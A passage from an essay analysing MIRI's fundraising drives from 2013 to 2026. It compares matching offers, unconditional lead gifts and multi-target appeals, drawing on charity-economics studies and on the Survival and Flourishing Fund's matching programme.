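| Donor has promised €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Donor will add 50% to each gift, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| Donor will add 100% to each gift, up to €60,000 | €92 | €185 |

Announcing the €60,000 gift nearly doubled the average donation without changing how many people gave. People gave less when the opera used the same money as a match than when it just announced the gift. Slightly more people may have responded to the match, 4.2% compared with 3.5%, but that difference could easily be chance. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity free to choose should announce the large gift without a match. If the donor insists on matching, the charity should still accept, because it receives more than it would from an ordinary appeal.

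If the Munich result applied to MIRI, its winter 2014 appeal emphasized the wrong gift. MIRI put the $100,000 match at the top and mentioned Thiel's unconditional $150,000 only in a footnote, although unconditional gifts like his had worked best in Munich.

Other trials make it hard to predict how any particular group will respond to a match. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, tested two matches on nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity and found only weak evidence that either worked. Active supporters tended to respond well, while lapsed ones either ignored the offer or reacted badly. A match may also reduce later giving. Karlan and List describe a study by the economist Stephan Meier in which a 50% match made Zurich students more likely to contribute at first, but those who received it gave less than the comparison group in the long run.

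The largest of the recent trials involved 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. In *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck, who co-authored the trial, reports that matching raised total giving there by 37%. He attributes the difference from Munich to income, since poor donors are much more sensitive to price. MIRI's larger donors, many of them in the technology industry, were probably more like the opera's customers.

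As a rough guide, suppose that a 1:1 match increased MIRI's gifts by the same 19% that Karlan and List found. The other donors in a drive that reached its $200,000 cap would then have given about $168,000 without the offer, so the match would account for about $32,000 of their gifts. The $400,000 drive would have brought in $32,000 of new money if the matchers would have given their $200,000 anyway, and $232,000 if they would have given nothing. The answer therefore depends far more on what the matchers would have done than on how the other donors responded, and MIRI's 2015 statement points toward the lower figure. Neither figure is a real estimate, because Karlan and List excluded people who had previously given more than $1,000, and MIRI's drives depended on a few gifts of that size or larger.

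### The 3:1 offer

MIRI credited the 3:1 rate for the early finish of the winter 2013 drive, and thought it had "worked even better than we hoped". Karlan and List's results give some reason for doubt, since tripling the match did not lead their donors to give more. But those donors gave about $45 on average, while MIRI was asking for more than a hundred times as much, and people considering a $5,000 gift may pay closer attention to the terms of the match.

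MIRI's offer also differed from Karlan and List's 3:1 match, which applied to gifts of any size. MIRI's new donors got the higher rate only if they reached $5,000, so someone planning to give $3,000 had a strong reason to find another $2,000. Huck and Rasul later found that if a large donor insists on matching, the charity does best with a scheme that does not match every gift at the same rate. Huck's summary recommends matching only above a threshold, or setting a personal threshold just above each donor's previous gift. MIRI's $5,000 threshold may have done more than the ratio to attract the ten new large donors.

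The new large donors could also have come for other reasons. The six-month pledges and employer matches made $5,000 easier to reach with or without Thiel's money. MIRI warned that it might never be able to offer 3:1 matching again, so some donors may have brought forward gifts they were already planning. McCaleb became a large donor that winter, apparently without the match. MIRI did not publish how many new large donors it usually gained.

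A proper test would have offered the higher rate to a randomly chosen half of the eligible supporters. MIRI might have learned little even from that, because if ten people gave and the offer made no difference, they would still split seven to three or more unevenly between the two groups about a third of the time.

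## What did MIRI and related groups do afterwards?

After MIRI filled its winter 2013 match early, it referred undecided donors to CFAR, whose own matching challenge was still open. CFAR's drive went up to $150,000, and Matt Wage, who had gone into finance to give more away, was matching the last $50,000.

### Five targets in place of a match

MIRI gave up matching in the summer of 2015, on the grounds that most of its large donors would give anyway. Nate Soares had by then taken over from Muehlhauser as director. He ran a multi-target fundraiser, a drive that states what the charity would do at each of several funding levels. MIRI (2015) set five:

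| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue its current work with a year's money in reserve, and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to ten core researchers, and hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5 million | Hire someone to recruit leading mathematicians, and make more competitive job offers |
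| $3 million | Strengthen its operations, hold conferences and programming tournaments, and build up reserves |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

The drive lasted six weeks and raised $631,957 from 263 donors. It passed the first target with four weeks left and the second with about one week left. If MIRI had capped the drive at $250,000, as it had Thiel's match in 2013, it might have stopped fundraising after two weeks.

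The targets motivated at least one donor, who gave $540 "so we can hit the type-theory goal." Another donor, who had already given about $15,000, revived matching privately by offering to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001. This donor thought the matching money was unlikely to go to MIRI soon otherwise. Five people accepted the offer. The unusual amount made it easy to see who was responding to the match, which had been impossible in MIRI's own matched drives, although some of the five might have given $1,000 anyway.

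Donors could also check whether MIRI had carried out its plans. According to MIRI (2016), the core research team doubled from three to six in 2015. MIRI slowed its hiring in early 2016 to give new staff time to settle in. The type theory job was still open that summer, and the team still had fewer than ten researchers in September.

The summer 2015 total was 58% higher than the previous summer's matched total, and the winter total of $328,148 was 64% higher than the previous winter's. MIRI judged the experiment a success. But it had introduced the new format just as the whole field was attracting more money. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines more capable than people, had come out in the summer of 2014. Early in 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research grants, which the Future of Life Institute distributed.

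MIRI's contributions rose 28% in 2015, to $1,584,109. Three new sources together gave about $523,000:

- an anonymous donor, who made a one-time gift of $219,000
- the Future of Life Institute, which gave $166,943 in grants
- Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a group that raises money from poker players, and its parent foundation, which gave at least $137,023

That is more than the whole increase of about $347,000, and it helped replace donations from Thiel, MIRI's winter matcher, who stopped giving that year. MIRI also no longer believed in matching. Because so much else changed, the 2015 totals can't show that targets raise more than a match.

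The next drive used much the same format but did less well. In autumn 2016 MIRI asked for at least $750,000 and raised $589,248 from 251 donors. It had warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. Other gifts in November and December made up the shortfall of about $160,000. MIRI had skipped its usual winter drive, so some of those donors may have been giving at their usual time of year. MIRI lost little by missing the target, but it would also have lost the matchers' money if the drive had relied on a truly conditional match.

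That year Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave MIRI $500,000, despite doubts about its research approach. This was almost as much as the drive's 251 donors had given combined. Open Philanthropy's total on MIRI's list of contributors has since reached $15.9 million.

### Matching returns with outside money

In December 2017 MIRI joined a matching challenge run by Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley and the poker player Dan Smith, with support from REG. They offered to match gifts 1:1 to MIRI and nine other groups, starting with $1 million and later doubling it. MIRI reached its $300,000 matching cap and passed all three of its own funding targets, the highest of which was $1.25 million (MIRI, 2017). It counted the matching money toward those targets, so each dollar a donor gave counted as two.

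A year later, in the Double-Up Drive, Smith and three other players offered to match up to $200,000 in donations to MIRI and REG. MIRI (2018) again combined the match with funding targets, this time of $500,000 and $1.2 million.

These matchers came from outside MIRI's board and its small circle of regular supporters, and they were backing several charities at once. Money that MIRI's donors failed to claim might have gone to one of the other charities, which made the match less valuable to donors who liked those charities too.

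Matching also mattered less to MIRI's budget by then. MIRI had raised about $4.3 million in 2018 before the end of November, and the full $200,000 would have been less than 5% of that. In 2017, after a single gift of $1.01 million and a $1.25 million payment from Open Philanthropy, MIRI had suggested that it might be a good year for its long-time supporters to consider other projects.

MIRI ran another drive in 2019 and then none for six years. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made them unnecessary.

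### The drive of December 2025

When MIRI returned to its donors in 2025, it had largely given up the research that the earlier drives paid for. From about 2022 it had worked instead on warning the public and policymakers about superintelligent AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI did not know how many of its old donors would fund this work.

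MIRI (2025) set a goal of $6 million because it expected to end 2025 with $10 million and wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at its projected 2026 spending of about $8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, would match the first $1.6 million of gifts 1:1. Donors would therefore have to give $4.4 million to reach the goal, the last $2.8 million of it unmatched. The appeal also had a stretch target of $10 million, so it combined a match with funding levels like those of 2015.

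Gifts came slowly at first. At one point the progress bar showed $547,024, about half of it matching money. One reader projected that donors would give only about $368,000 by the deadline and feared that MIRI would lose more than $1 million of the match. The reader gave about $1,000 and publicised the drive on Twitter.

The projection was far too low. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $514,853 in donations before 25 December, $705,157 over the next six days and $582,427 on 31 December. The total was $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, or $3.4 million with the match. This was 57% of the goal, but the most that any MIRI drive had raised. The 195 new donors gave 38% of the donations.

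The fear of losing the match probably explains some of the late rush. Much of it could have come anyway, because 31 December is also the last day Americans can make gifts that count toward that year's taxes.

According to MIRI's final figures, donors still needed to give about $380,000 to claim the full match when the last day began. Someone giving in mid-December therefore had much better reason than a donor in 2014 to expect that their gift would trigger matching money. MIRI's first count of donations, in January, was just over $1.6 million. MIRI later added cheques in the post, employers' contributions and other gifts that arrived after the new year.

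About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The supporters MIRI thanked by name included Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall, who had put up matching money alongside Tallinn in summer 2014. This time, their gifts helped to claim matching money from Tallinn.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. MIRI mentioned no matching condition on either gift, and together they were nearly four times what the drive had raised. The anonymous gift is good evidence for the value of publishing a target, since the donor set out to fill the gap the drive had left. MIRI did not connect Moskovitz's gift to the drive in the same way. With this money, MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

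### Was Tallinn's match counterfactual?

The fund's rules are stricter than anything MIRI published in 2013 or 2014. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a charity must send proof of its gifts, and the fund checks them before Tallinn pays. Gifts from Tallinn or organisations he funds do not count. If the charity raises only part of the money, the fund pays a partial match, as long as at least $10,000 of matching money is due for the quarter.

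A part-time employee of the fund wrote in an online discussion that any money MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. If gifts had stopped on Christmas Eve, MIRI would have claimed only about a third of the $1.6 million. The match was probably real for people deciding whether to give that month.

The same employee guessed that the fund would have given MIRI only slightly less if it had never asked for a match, so most of the money might have come as an ordinary grant. By choosing a match, MIRI risked losing that money in exchange for a somewhat larger offer and a better appeal to donors.

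If the fund would have given $1.4 million without the match, and the match increased other donations by the 19% that Karlan and List found, then the match accounted for $200,000 of the fund's money and about $288,000 of the donations, or roughly a seventh of the $3.4 million total. Both assumptions could be well off, but the match would account for less than half of the total unless the employee's guess was badly wrong.

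The fund offers more to charities that accept matching. Its expert evaluators estimate how much good each grant would do, and an algorithm then adds the expected value of the outside gifts needed to claim the match. If those gifts would make a grant look 50% more valuable, the algorithm raises the evaluators' valuations of that charity by 50% before dividing the money.

This may credit the match with money the charity would have received anyway. Donors can plan or promise their gifts before the fund announces the match, and they don't have to know about it. Applicants can exclude particular donors from the match, which would help if they excluded their regular supporters.

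### Other groups with the same match

The fund introduced matching in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the money it recommended that year. Tallinn was the only funder. Each group chose its own rate, and 22 of them chose 1:1. These are some of the pledges to groups working on AI safety and policy, with the outside gifts that each would need to claim the full amount:

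| Group | Most that Tallinn would pay | Paid per outside dollar | Outside gifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1 | $1,392,000 |
| PIBBSS | $994,000 | $1 | $994,000 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $1 | $928,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | $0.25 | $2,784,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | $0.25 | $2,000,000 |
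| METR | $428,000 | $1 | $428,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $26,000 | $1 | $26,000 |

MIRI's pledge was the largest. The fund had also awarded MIRI $215,000 earlier in the process, bringing the total to the $1.6 million cited in MIRI's appeal. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among the fund's twelve evaluators that year, which could look like a conflict of interest. However, their panel recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's money, and a separate panel of three recommended nearly all the rest.

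The low rates work in the opposite way to Thiel's 3:1 offer. A charity that accepts a match of 25 cents on the dollar has a less attractive offer to advertise to donors, but the algorithm gives its application more weight because the charity must raise four dollars to claim each dollar from Tallinn. A low rate suits a group that already expects large gifts from other funders.

For the smallest groups, the $10,000 minimum can matter more than the matching rate. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for simulating competition between AI developers, told donors it had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any matching funds. A $1,000 gift that raised its total from $9,000 to $10,000 would bring in $10,000 of matching funds, while the next $1,000 would bring in only $1,000.

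As in its early drives, MIRI used a deadline and a progress bar, and Tallinn was the matcher. But charities of all kinds use these methods, and MIRI had stopped using matching for a time. The fund began its programme more than a decade after those early drives and explains it without mentioning them. It wants to bring in other funders, make charities less dependent on its own money and rely partly on other donors' judgment about how much each group should receive. Tallinn's experience as a matcher may have influenced the design, but there is no direct evidence that the results of 2013 and 2014 persuaded him or anyone else to adopt it.

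The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the programme for its 2026 round, again with Tallinn's money. MIRI does not appear to have announced another winter drive by early December 2026. Its recent posts include a memo on China's position on AI governance and an offer of 1,000 free electronic copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.
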